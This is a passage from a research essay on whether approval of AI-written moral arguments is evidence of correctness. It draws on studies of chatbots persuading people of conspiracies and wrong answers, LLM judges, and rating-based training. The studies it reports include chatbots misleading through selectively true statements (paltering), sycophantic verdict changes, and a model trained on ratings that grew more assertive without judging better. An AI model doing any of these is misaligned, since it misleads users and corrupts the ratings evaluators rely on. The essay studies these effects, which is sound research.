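Since 15% of conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points and the overall average was a 4.8-point increase, the other 85% would have raised belief by about 8 points. So when the chatbot did argue for a conspiracy, the accuracy instruction reduced its effect from 11.9 points to about 8, a cut of about a third. The paper describes this reduction as 67%, but 67% appears to be the share of the effect that remained. Its direct comparison of the two sides is consistent with this. On theories the chatbot was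 willing to argue both ways, the true side's advantage was only 3.2 points, though this was statistically significant.

A both-sides test needs to distinguish whether accurate facts weaken a misleading argument or lead the model to abandon it, though the difference doesn't matter to someone using a chatbot. The test is meant to find out whether raters can recognise the better conclusion when a model argues for each side as well as it can. If the model abandons one side halfway through a text, raters will seem more discerning than they are. Researchers can catch this problem by checking that readers can identify each text's assigned side.

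The false side remained somewhat persuasive because a chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false. It can emphasise suggestive facts, leave out the context that explains them, or put two true statements together so that they imply something false. Psychologists call this paltering. For example, the US government has carried out secret experiments on its own citizens. A chatbot could mention this while discussing the claim that aircraft spray chemicals, without mentioning the lack of evidence for the spraying.

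Even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a conspiracy, belief in the conspiracy rose by 13.4 points in the first experiment, 9.7 in the second and 8.2 in the third. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random within each experiment, so theories with more real facts behind them may also have been easier to argue for. Still, a fact-checker examining one sentence at a time would have found little to object to in many of the conversations that misled people.

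### Advice from a chatbot that is always wrong

Conspiracy theories are long and complicated, and participants could rarely work out the answer for themselves. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, whose review proposed testing whether people can be persuaded either way, have since worked with colleagues on questions where reasoning should help. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real billiard ball.

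Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told which answer to defend. On the first four questions, a helpful adviser always defended the right answer, an unhelpful one always defended the wrong answer, and a mixed one did each half the time. On the fifth question, the adviser argued against the participant's original answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others received no feedback.

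In the most demanding version, with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Accepted the wrong answer, no feedback | Accepted the wrong answer, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

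These figures are for participants who talked with the adviser. Without feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong did 10 points better than the one that had always been right, but the difference was not statistically significant. With feedback, people learned to distrust the bad adviser, but they were also much more likely to believe the good adviser when it finally argued for something false.

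People were far easier to persuade when they were unsure. In an earlier experiment without feedback, the fifth question was one the participant had answered with little confidence. The advisers changed about 89% of verdicts, whatever their record and whether or not they were arguing for the truth. As with the reversals that Tamura and colleagues measured, this share is roughly the excess approval a both-sides test would find, so a participant's acceptance of an answer would be almost no evidence that it was correct.

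Truth did have an advantage among confident people. Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the model's earlier record could not explain the result. Arguments for the truth succeeded 81% of the time and arguments for falsehoods 71%. Among people who had been 50% confident in their first answer, a model had an estimated 83% chance of talking someone out of a wrong answer and an 82% chance of talking someone out of a correct one. Among those who had been 90% confident, the chances were 77% and 60%, so confidence protected people mainly when they were right.

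This suggests that people were drawing on real knowledge rather than just being stubborn. But confidence alone is a poor way to select reliable raters. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong.

The advantage may also come partly from models defending their own answers. A model that argues for the truth is usually arguing for the answer it would have given anyway, and Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for their own answers. Jones and colleagues partly separated the effect of truth from the effect of belief by testing human advisers, who succeeded 65% of the time when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood. They argued for the truth about equally well whether they had originally got the question right or wrong, so believing the right answer did not explain their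 persuasiveness. For GPT-5, the model in the same experiment, the gap was smaller (78% against 63%) and narrowly missed statistical significance.

Models sometimes conceded when they had to defend a falsehood, as they did under the accuracy instruction. This happened in 8% of these conversations, compared with one in 1,467 when they defended the truth. Nearly half of the concessions came from a single puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. A model assigned the wrong answer had to maintain that the starter would reach half its day-10 size on day 5 instead of day 9. When Jones and colleagues excluded conversations with concessions, the overall truth advantage shrank and fell just short of statistical significance, but the link with confidence remained.

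The content of the conversations mattered much more here than ChatGPT's reasons did in the footbridge case. Some of the 420 students saw only a message claiming that a particular answer was correct. These messages changed 17% of verdicts on the final question, while conversations changed 42%. Messages without reasons were also no more persuasive when they were true. On the earlier questions, when there was no feedback, they persuaded people of true answers 25% of the time and false ones 32%. A back-and-forth exchange seems to give people a chance to notice a bad argument, but it also makes the adviser more persuasive in general. This fits a Penn State study described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026). People in that study trusted chatbots more when they were more conversational, even if the information was plainly wrong.

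Ratings were sometimes a better guide to the truth than verdicts. In the experiment where every adviser changed about 89% of verdicts, people still estimated that the helpful adviser had been wrong less often than the others, rating it 3.0 on a 7-point scale compared with 4.0. They had noticed some difference in accuracy but didn't act on it. With conspiracy theories, however, ratings favoured the misleading side. Known-answer items can show which pattern holds for a given group of raters and rating question.

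### Persuading people who are paid to be right

Participants in those reasoning experiments earned nothing extra for choosing correctly, so some may not have thought very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to a ten-question quiz. Some took it alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant who earned money for being persuasive. The persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random for each question. A follow-up study used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

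Each question had only two options, so the results translate directly into approval rates. The last two columns below follow from the accuracy figures.

| Persuader | Right answers when alone | After an argument for the right answer | After an argument for the wrong answer | Excess approval | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 27 points | 65% |
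| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 16 points | 67% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 26 points | 66% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood. Both effects were larger than those of paid humans, who moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. DeepSeek raised it by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5.

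Measured in percentage points, the models changed accuracy more when arguing for falsehoods than when arguing for the truth. But most people already knew the answers, which left fewer people for the true arguments to convert. When Claude argued for the truth, it closed 41% of the gap between the solo score and a perfect one (12.2 of 29.8 points). When it argued for a falsehood, it removed 22% of the correct answers that people gave alone (15.1 of 70.2). Measured this way, truth has a clear advantage, as it does for DeepSeek (34% against 23%) and paid humans (26% against 11%). Both measures are valid, so a researcher reporting a truth advantage needs to say which one they used. The two would agree on known-answer items that about half of people get right unaided.

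Prior knowledge also explains why about two thirds of accepted answers were right, since people who took the quiz alone did slightly better than that. If people had instead been evenly split, as on a contested dilemma, and Claude had converted the same proportions of each group, it would have won about 70% approval for true answers and 61% for false ones. Only 54% of accepted answers would then have been right. Even 54% may be too high, since Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among people who were unsure.

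Quiz takers became harder to fool. Their agreement with Claude's false arguments fell by about 1.6 points with each successive question, while their agreement with its true ones did not fall significantly. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, their overall agreement with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. The students without feedback showed no such learning. The quiz takers may have been more alert because they were paid for correct answers, and they had ten questions to learn from instead of five. But Claude's more frequent use of words such as "absolutely" and "definitely", which have little to do with evidence, accounted for part of its advantage over human persuaders.

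### How far this carries over to moral questions

All these results come from questions about facts or reasoning. Jones and colleagues say it is unclear how well theirs apply to politics and ethics, where people often hold strong views tied to their identity. Such views might make people harder to persuade without making them better judges. On the reasoning questions, researchers could see that confident people held on to right answers more firmly than wrong ones. On the nurse's dilemma, a rater who rejects the argument for withholding may have recognised a bad argument or may just dislike lying, and researchers can't use an answer key to tell which.

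The accuracy instruction would probably help less, too. It worked by removing false claims, which the case for a conspiracy theory typically contains. Both arguments in the nurse's dilemma can be written without a false sentence. The man did ask a direct question, and he does have very little time left to recover from the answer. The two sides disagree over how much each fact matters. A fact-checker should remove an invented study of grieving patients from either text, but doing so would not determine what the nurse ought to do. The instruction should be more useful when a moral disagreement depends largely on facts, such as whether a punishment deters crime.

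Misleading omissions are also harder to identify in moral arguments. We can call an argument for a conspiracy theory misleading because the full evidence points the other way. An argument for withholding the news that barely mentions the man's right to know also omits something important, but someone who thinks that right counts for little in his last hours would disagree.

Moral advice also rarely comes with the kind of feedback that taught students to distrust a bad adviser. If the nurse tells the man and he dies in distress, that is relevant, but it doesn't prove that telling him was wrong, because nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise and a right decision can turn out badly. People could therefore rely on a poor moral adviser for years without finding out. Bad moral advice is difficult to correct for similar reasons. The second chatbot in the conspiracy experiments could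 rebut specific false claims, but in the nurse's case it could only offer the opposing argument, which may be just as persuasive.

People may be better at spotting a bad moral argument than a bad scientific one, because most have far more practice with promises, loyalty and honesty than with the physics of billiard balls. Landes and colleagues found that readers rated selfish advice about half as highly as altruistic advice, although the selfish advice still changed their answers. Consensus cases, where the answer is hardly in doubt, can partly test this ability. If raters reject a capable argument that the marathon runner may take the shortcut, they can resist persuasion on at least that kind of moral question. But they might reject it because the answer is familiar, and contested dilemmas have no familiar answer to rely on.

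Questions with known answers are therefore better for identifying unreliable raters than for confirming that raters are reliable. If most raters accept a well-argued wrong answer about a medical test, we have little reason to trust their approval on a harder question that nobody can check.

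## Whether ethicists or language models make better raters

The people who accepted false arguments in those experiments were mostly students and members of the public. If such people also approve of arguments for both sides of a moral dilemma, a researcher could look for better raters. Candidates include professional ethicists, who assess moral arguments for a living, and language models, which can rate thousands of texts in an afternoon.

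A both-sides test can compare these panels if each panel reads the same texts, answers the same questions and has its own no-argument group. The main figure to compare is the upper limit on how many of a panel's approvals can be correct. Here are some invented results for the nurse's dilemma.

| Panel | Approve telling | Approve withholding | Excess approval | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 80% | 74% | 54 points | 52% |
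| Ethicists | 72% | 30% | 2 points | 71% |
| Language models | 92% | 88% | 80 points | 51% |

The ethicists look like much better raters. But if 71% of ethicists who read no argument also choose telling, then the texts changed almost nobody's mind, and the ceiling only reflects opinions the ethicists already had, which may be wrong. Every panel should therefore answer the known-answer items too.

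Small panels also look better than they are, because chance gaps between the two sides raise their measured ceiling. Ethicists are hard to recruit (the Wharton contest had 18 experts), and with only ten per side, a true ceiling of 50% could easily come out as 56%. For a fair comparison, the researcher can repeatedly draw ten lay raters per side at random and calculate the ceiling for each draw.

### Philosophical training and steady verdicts

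There are good reasons to expect ethicists to do better. The argument for withholding the news might include the claim that honesty doesn't require anyone to volunteer every painful truth. An ethicist should notice that the nurse would not be volunteering anything, because the man has asked directly. An ethicist also knows the usual case for telling, and so has the main objections in mind even when reading only the argument for withholding.

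Some evidence supports this. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. They also cite a study in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments and evidence better than several other groups, including schoolteachers.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own experiments are less encouraging. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave philosophers, other academics and non-academics the same moral cases in different orders. Philosophers rated diverting a trolley at a switch and pushing a stranger off a footbridge as morally equivalent 54% of the time when they judged the switch case first, and 73% when they judged the footbridge case first. The figures for non-academics were 53% and 68%.

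These philosophers may not have known the cases well or had settled opinions about them. In a 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore asked 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy about their familiarity, expertise and earlier views, and compared them with 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Order effects were no smaller among the philosophers, even those who knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise in it or said their opinion was already stable. Professors who specialised in ethics rated the two trolley cases as equivalent 26% of the time in one order and 56% in the other. For the remaining philosophers the figures were 42% and 52%, though the larger shift among ethicists could be due to chance.

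Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that would save the same number on average. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, but only 32% did when the same options were worded in terms of lives saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

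We can score these results as a both-sides test by treating each wording as an argument for the option it favours. Among philosophers, 79% accepted the gamble and 68% accepted the certain option, each under the wording that favoured it, for an excess of 47 points over 100%. ChatGPT's advice produced an excess of 38 points in the first footbridge experiment, even though neither wording here gives a reason for its option. The comparison is rough, because both programmes save the same number of people on average and many participants may have had no real preference. Some people may also read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make their choices more reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt this explanation, because the pattern changed when people saw a similar problem first.

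Half the participants were told to reflect, consider arguments for and against, and imagine other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first trolley case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for the other participants, and they were less likely to rate the two cases as equivalent. But the order of the cases influenced both groups equally. Still, 98 seconds is very little time to reflect, and an ethicist reviewing a hospital's AI system could spend an afternoon on one case.

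A later study found a modest advantage for experts. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and lay people on five moral scenarios, each designed to produce a different bias. In one scenario, a man on a pier can divert a shark from five swimmers, but it will then kill a fisherman. Lay people's agreement that the man should do so depended on whether the question mentioned the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The effect on philosophers was not significant. But the wording of the gambling problem affected both groups, and the overall effect was not significantly smaller for philosophers. They conclude that nobody can predict without testing where philosophers will have an advantage.

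All of this research tests the order and wording of cases, so it provides little evidence about how ethicists respond to arguments. An ethicist whose judgment changes when a case describes people being "saved" rather than people who "die" might still reject a fallacy that most readers miss.

### Rationalising and prior theories

Philosophical skill could also make raters worse, if they use it to defend verdicts they reached for other reasons. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports some evidence for this. At the end of the first experiment, participants said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. The doctrine would explain why someone may divert the trolley but not push the stranger. Among philosophers who had judged the switch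 case first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had judged the footbridge case first. When a second pair of cases was also presented in the order that favored the same answer, the figures were 70% and 28%. Non-philosophers' answers did not depend on the order.

Schwitzgebel thinks the same factors influence philosophers' verdicts as everyone else's, and that philosophers' training helps them find principles to justify those verdicts afterwards. A reader of his blog objected that drawing principles from judgements about cases is a respectable method in ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that the method has a problem if the judgements depend on something philosophers would consider irrelevant, such as which case came first.

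The follow-up did not reproduce the effect on the doctrine: 59% of philosophers endorsed it in one order and 62% in the other. But philosophers' opinions on a different principle, about harming people face to face, depended on which version of the footbridge case they read. The evidence that philosophers rationalise is therefore mixed, while the evidence that order affects their verdicts is fairly strong.

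Ethicists may also use their theories to decide a case before they read any argument. Someone who thinks lying is always wrong will probably reject withholding the news, and a utilitarian may accept it because it spares the man pain. If the panel has more people of one kind, their side will win more approval however good the texts are. Having a theory doesn't guarantee consistent verdicts either. Schwitzgebel recalls that ethicists who judged acts mainly by their consequences tended to show larger order effects than other ethicists.

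No published study seems to have tested ethicists on a model's opposing arguments, so we do not know how much their training would protect them. A useful experiment would give ethicists and lay people the same texts and record each ethicist's theoretical views and prior verdict. It could also include a second version of each text with a deliberate flaw, such as the claim about volunteering painful truths, because it is often much clearer whether a step in an argument follows than what the nurse should do. If ethicists rejected the flawed versions much more often than the sound ones, and lay people didn't, that would be direct evidence that ethicists have the skill that makes them attractive as raters.

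### Language models as judges

A model that seems even-handed when it answers moral questions may still take sides when it rates answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to whether live music is more enjoyable than recordings. The models could always choose a neutral answer or declare a tie. They were often neutral when they answered the questions, but much less so when they compared texts arguing opposite sides or judged debates.

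Judges that scored one text at a time were sometimes more neutral. Radharapu and colleagues found that these judges often gave opposing texts the same score when both were well argued. This resembles double approval, but the judges were told to score qualities such as relevance and depth, which opposing texts can share. The prompt seems to have made GPT-4o more likely to grade the texts like essays. When the researchers replaced the arguments with one-word answers, GPT-4o gave very low scores. People in the footbridge experiment, by contrast, followed bare recommendations as readily as full arguments.

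Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked models for verdicts instead of quality scores. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each party, and 20 judge set-ups (different models, or the same model with more or less reasoning) read one argument from each side and decided the case. Because advocates were assigned to parties at random, each would have won about half its cases if argument quality made no difference. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of cases, depending on the judge.

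Another of their trials comes closer to a both-sides test. Each judge first decided the cases without arguments, then read one argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite verdict in a new prompt. The share of verdicts that changed is roughly the excess approval, as with the reversals in Japan. If a judge would otherwise give the same verdict every time, and accepts any argument for that verdict, a reversal rate of *r* also gives a ceiling of 1/(1 + *r*).

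| Judge model | Changed verdict after one opposing argument | Approximate ceiling | Changed verdict when two arguments swapped places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 7% | 93% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 90% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 85% | 17% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 74% | 57% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 55% | 58% |
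| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 93% | 52% | 26% |

Some models would approve the arguments for both sides in almost every case, while others would resist most opposing arguments. The more resistant models were not necessarily right, since experienced judges had disagreed about every case.

A judge can also seem resistant to persuasion because it is confused. When GPT-5 nano read both sides' arguments, the quality of the advocates influenced it less than it influenced almost any other judge. But swapping the order of the arguments changed most of its verdicts, and showing it a single opposing argument changed even more of them. Suttle and Lillis think it often couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones and was choosing partly at random.

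Showing a model its own earlier answer can make the model easier to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of trials when the researchers included its first verdict in the conversation before presenting the opposing argument, compared with 11% when they left it out. They attribute the difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A both-sides test should therefore give a model each text in a new conversation, without its earlier verdicts.

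### Whether models can stand in for people

Even a consistent model might respond to different things than people do. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. They matched 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. They then had eight models, including GPT-5.5, take the role of the original poster and judge whether each reply changed their view.

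The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, while random guessing would have misjudged about half. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both people and models. But people responded more to new material and assertive language, while models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Models also gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. So if an argument for telling the dying man dwells on his grief, it might persuade people more easily than models.

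These differences mean that a model's approval rate is a poor estimate of the public's, though they don't show that people are better judges. Using several models may not help much, because eight models with the same bias can be mistaken for eight independent raters, and Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than with people.

A model's ratings also depend on the role it is given. When Chen and colleagues asked eight models to predict whether a reply would persuade the poster, instead of playing the poster, all eight accepted fewer replies. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the reported error rates imply that acceptance fell from about 80% to 20%. In a both-sides test, this model could often approve both arguments or reject most arguments, depending on the role in the prompt.

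### Training a model to win ratings for its arguments

If high ratings are a good sign of sound moral judgement, training a model to earn higher ratings should improve its judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested this idea at Google DeepMind, using a small version of the company's Gemma 4 model. They hoped that a model that learned to argue well would also judge well. The training worked as follows:

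1. A larger model found moral conflicts in four classic novels. Logic-checking software confirmed that no action could satisfy both of the duties in conflict, leaving 156 dilemmas.
2. The small model argued about each dilemma from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. It wrote eight answers to each prompt.
3. The same model compared every pair of answers in both orders and chose the better argument. If its choice changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
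4. The researchers adjusted the model so that it would produce more answers like the winners, with a penalty for answers longer than the others in their group.

The model learned only from ratings of argument quality, without being told which resolution of a dilemma was right. Those ratings were reasonably similar to people's. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, the untrained model gave a consistent preference for about two thirds. On those pairs, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time, and 93% of the time when people strongly preferred one argument.

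The researchers then tested the model on tasks it had not trained on.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect or hedged | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator of a conflict, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chooses the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

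The first two rows look like progress. On ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, reordering the options changed less than half as many verdicts as before, and the model gave more direct advice. It also used "must" and "should" much more often, and "because" and "though" less often. In its own ratings, the model rewarded words of obligation more than any other feature of style.

The model's moral judgement did not improve with its style. The narrator measure is much like a both-sides test, because it presents the model with a conflict from each party's point of view. The model agreed with both narrators, and so approved two opposing accounts, about as often after training as before. Its accuracy on the fables fell by 3.1 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. A researcher who had checked only whether verdicts stayed the same when the order changed would have reported a large improvement.

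This is more direct evidence than the studies of human ratings can provide, because those studies measured approval of existing answers, whereas De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model to produce highly rated arguments and observed what else changed. They suggest that a model rewarded for reaching firm verdicts learns to rely on whatever premises the user supplies. Two variations on the training, one with artificial dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, had the same general result, though both resulting models sided with narrators slightly more often than the main model did.

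Consistency was also easy to produce without training. With four carefully chosen examples in the prompt, the original model changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time when the order changed, and it sided with both narrators less often (26.8%). But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of posts.

The experiment has important limits. It used a small model and ran each version of the training only once. The model also judged its own output, so the results may reflect a preference for familiar writing rather than a general problem with rewarding good arguments. Training against a separate, stronger judge would help settle this. Each fable has only one accepted moral, so lower scores may partly reflect the model interpreting stories less well. The training also rewarded arguments for an assigned framework, which is not quite the same as rewarding moral advice that people approve of.

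No people rated the trained model's arguments, so we do not know whether people would have preferred its new style. They might well have, since Chen and colleagues found that assertive language made replies more persuasive to people.

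## What double approval proves and what it does not

Suppose a both-sides test of the nurse's dilemma ends in double approval, with 80% of one group accepting the argument for telling and 74% of another accepting the argument for withholding. The case against relying on such approval has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The two conclusions are incompatible, so at most one is correct.
2. One of them is correct.
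3. Raters who approved an argument judged its conclusion to be correct.
4. Arguments for assigned sides resemble the answers people read when researchers use ratings to validate a model.
5. Therefore, approval of the model's answer to this dilemma is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Approval is weak evidence that a conclusion is correct, and how weak depends on the two approval rates. In double approval, both rates lie between 50% and 100%, so neither can be more than twice the other. Approval can therefore at most double the odds that a conclusion is correct, or halve them if raters favour the wrong side. Starting from even odds, the probability that the conclusion is correct ends up between 33% and 67%. With approval rates of 80% and 74%, the range is 48% to 52%.

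Double approval on one dilemma supports only a narrow conclusion. The model's own answer may still be right, the raters may have been sensible, and approval may track correctness better on other dilemmas. A general claim about approval would need a set of dilemmas chosen without regard to how easily a model can argue both sides.

### When both options are acceptable

Many real dilemmas have more than one acceptable choice. If the nurse may either tell the man or withhold the news, then "the nurse may tell him" and "the nurse may withhold the news" are both true, so people who accept either claim are correct, and double approval is a sign of good judgement. This objection succeeds against a test that asks what the nurse may do, but not against one that asks which option the nurse has more reason to choose.

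Raters may not read the wording that carefully, though. Someone who thinks both options are fine might say yes to "the nurse has more reason to tell him" to show they don't object to telling. The verdict question can detect this because "neither is better" is one of its answers. Suppose readers of the argument for telling divide into 45% for telling, 40% for neither and 15% for withholding, while readers of the other argument divide into 38% for withholding, 40% for neither and 22% for telling. Counting each "neither" as half a vote gives 65% and 58%, so excess approval falls from 54 points to 23, which removes more than half of the apparent persuasion.

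A case can also have strong reasons on both sides without the options being equally good. In Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, the researcher Pontus Strimling gives euthanasia and banning pornography as examples of issues with powerful arguments on both sides. A rater who finds good reasons in both of the nurse texts may well be right. But the reasons for withholding could still be better than the reasons for telling, and the nurse needs to know which are better. Raters who approve any option with some reason in its favor aren't making a mistake, but their approval can't help anyone choose.

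If the reasons are exactly balanced, both comparative claims are false, contrary to the premise that one of them is correct. Approval then looks like a worse guide to correctness, because with 100 raters on each side, none of the 154 approvals would be correct, instead of at most 80.

### What raters mean by "correct"

According to research cited by Moss et al. (2025), people disagree about whether particular moral questions have objective answers, and their views depend partly on whether the issue is controversial. A rater who sees the nurse's dilemma as a matter of personal outlook might call a conclusion "correct" and mean only that a decent person could hold it. Asking for the rater's own verdict removes some of this ambiguity, but probably not all.

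Verdicts can also change for reasons unrelated to any argument. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a personal conflict. The 2,159 participants each judged two dilemmas, then either saw a summary of forum users' opinions or did an unrelated task, and then judged again without seeing any arguments. Among those who learned only how the forum had divided, 15.9% of judgements changed or became less confident, compared with 5.3% in the control group. An AI's text might have a similar effect if it gives the impression that sensible people hold the view it defends.

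If most raters were approving the prose, the adviser or an apparent consensus, double approval would not show that they are bad at recognising correct conclusions, because they weren't trying to. But if researchers validate a model by asking similar people the same question, those ratings don't measure correctness either. Approval is therefore still weak evidence that a conclusion is correct, though for a different reason.

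### Reasonable readers who hear one side

A reasonable person who hears a good argument should normally become more confident in its conclusion. If one jury heard only the prosecution and another heard only the defence, they would be right to lean towards opposite verdicts. Two groups of raters who see different arguments can likewise disagree without anyone being irrational.

However, a rater can be rational without their approval being reliable. They can respond well to the evidence they have and still approve wrong conclusions at least as often as correct ones. Even if each juror thought carefully, their votes would mostly show which lawyer they had heard, not whether the defendant was guilty.

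How far a reader should move also depends on why the model took its side. Imagine an undecided reader who believes that the model picks the right side 80% of the time. The reader also believes that it manages a strong argument in 90% of cases when its side is right and 75% when its side is wrong. A strong argument for telling should then multiply the reader's odds by two numbers:

- for the model's choice of side, 0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4
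- for the strength of the argument, 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2

The odds become 4.8 to 1, a probability of 83% that telling is correct. If the reader knows that a coin toss chose the side, the factor of 4 in those odds becomes 1, because a coin is equally likely to pick either side whichever is correct. The odds are then 1.2 to 1, a probability of only 55%.

Readers who know about the coin toss should not, on average, move towards the side they read. In this example, a weak argument for telling should lower their confidence in telling to 29%. They can expect a strong argument 82.5% of the time and a weak one 17.5% of the time, and their final probabilities average 50%, which is where they started. This holds with any numbers, provided readers accurately expect how often strong arguments turn up, because the coin toss contains no information about ethics. If, over many dilemmas, informed raters still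 move towards whichever side they read, they have probably underestimated how well the model can argue for a wrong answer.

Yes-or-no verdicts can make small shifts in opinion look large. If everyone who reads the argument for telling ends up 55% confident in telling, and everyone who reads the argument for withholding ends up 55% confident in withholding, yes-or-no verdicts would produce an excess approval of 100 points. Measuring confidence would reveal that nobody in either group was more than slightly persuaded.

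A researcher could tell a random half of the raters about the coin toss before they read anything. If excess approval nearly disappears in that half, the other raters were mostly relying on the model's apparent judgement. That would be unsurprising, because bare recommendations changed about as many verdicts as full arguments in the footbridge experiments. Relying on an adviser is often sensible, but it makes validation by ratings circular, because approval that comes from trusting the model can't be a reason to trust it.

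### Models that choose their own side

In ordinary use, the model chooses its own conclusion, may mention its doubts, and isn't told to persuade anyone. A defender of rating-based validation could therefore say that the test measures how people respond to a model assigned to argue one side, and that ratings of candid advice might separate right answers from wrong ones much better.

This objection is serious, and experiments can partly test it. Carro and colleagues found that models seem to argue more persuasively for their own answers, but that alone would not help raters, because in ordinary use a model's wrong answers are also its own. Raters would benefit only if the model's wrong answers were less convincing than its right ones, perhaps because it hedges more when it is unsure. To test this, a researcher can let the model freely answer questions with known answers, then compare approval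 of its wrong answers with approval of its right ones. The questions would have to be hard for current models to make enough mistakes. If raters approved of 85% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, the test with assigned sides would have understated how well approval tracks correctness, at least on questions of fact.

The difference between free and assigned answers may be smaller than it sounds. In the first footbridge experiment, nobody assigned ChatGPT a side, yet people approved of its advice for either side. Users can also unintentionally assign a side by describing a quarrel from their own point of view. The small Google DeepMind model that learned from ratings of its arguments agreed with both parties in 44% of the conflicts it was given. Larger models may be more consistent, so researchers need to check this for each model they validate.

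### If there is no moral fact

The premise that one conclusion is correct may be false, because the nurse's question may not have an answer. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Joe Carlsmith doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, thinks we might still care a great deal about extending them in a way that is recognisably ours. On this view, the aim of moral advice is reflective endorsement.

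Double approval still casts doubt on approval as a sign of correctness under this standard. Suppose each rater would, after enough reflection, endorse either telling or withholding, and an approval is correct if it matches what that rater would endorse. Random assignment gives both groups about the same mix of people.

1. If a share *q* of raters would endorse telling on reflection, at most a share *q* of those who read the argument for telling can correctly approve it.
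2. At most 1 − *q* of those who read the argument for withholding can correctly approve that.
3. The two shares sum to 1, so with 100 raters on each side, at most 100 approvals can be correct.

For every 100 raters on each side, the nurse test produced 154 approvals in total. At least 54 of these, a number equal to the excess approval in points, therefore went to conclusions that the raters themselves would reject on reflection. Letting the right answer vary from person to person raises the maximum share of approvals that could be correct from 52% to 65%, which is still low.

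The weak point in this calculation is that a person's considered view might depend on which argument they read first. Carlsmith describes a similar difficulty for a future AI that wants human guidance about what counts as manipulation. The AI might foresee that people would answer differently depending on how it presented the question, so asking them would not settle the matter.

A researcher could look for this in the nurse's dilemma by giving everyone both arguments, with half the participants reading them in each order, and a week to think. If the two groups reach similar verdicts, people have a fairly stable view, and their approval of the first text they read was a poor guide to it. If the verdicts stay far apart, many people have no single reflective view for approval to reveal, and what they endorse depends on which argument they read first.

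### When one side clearly wins

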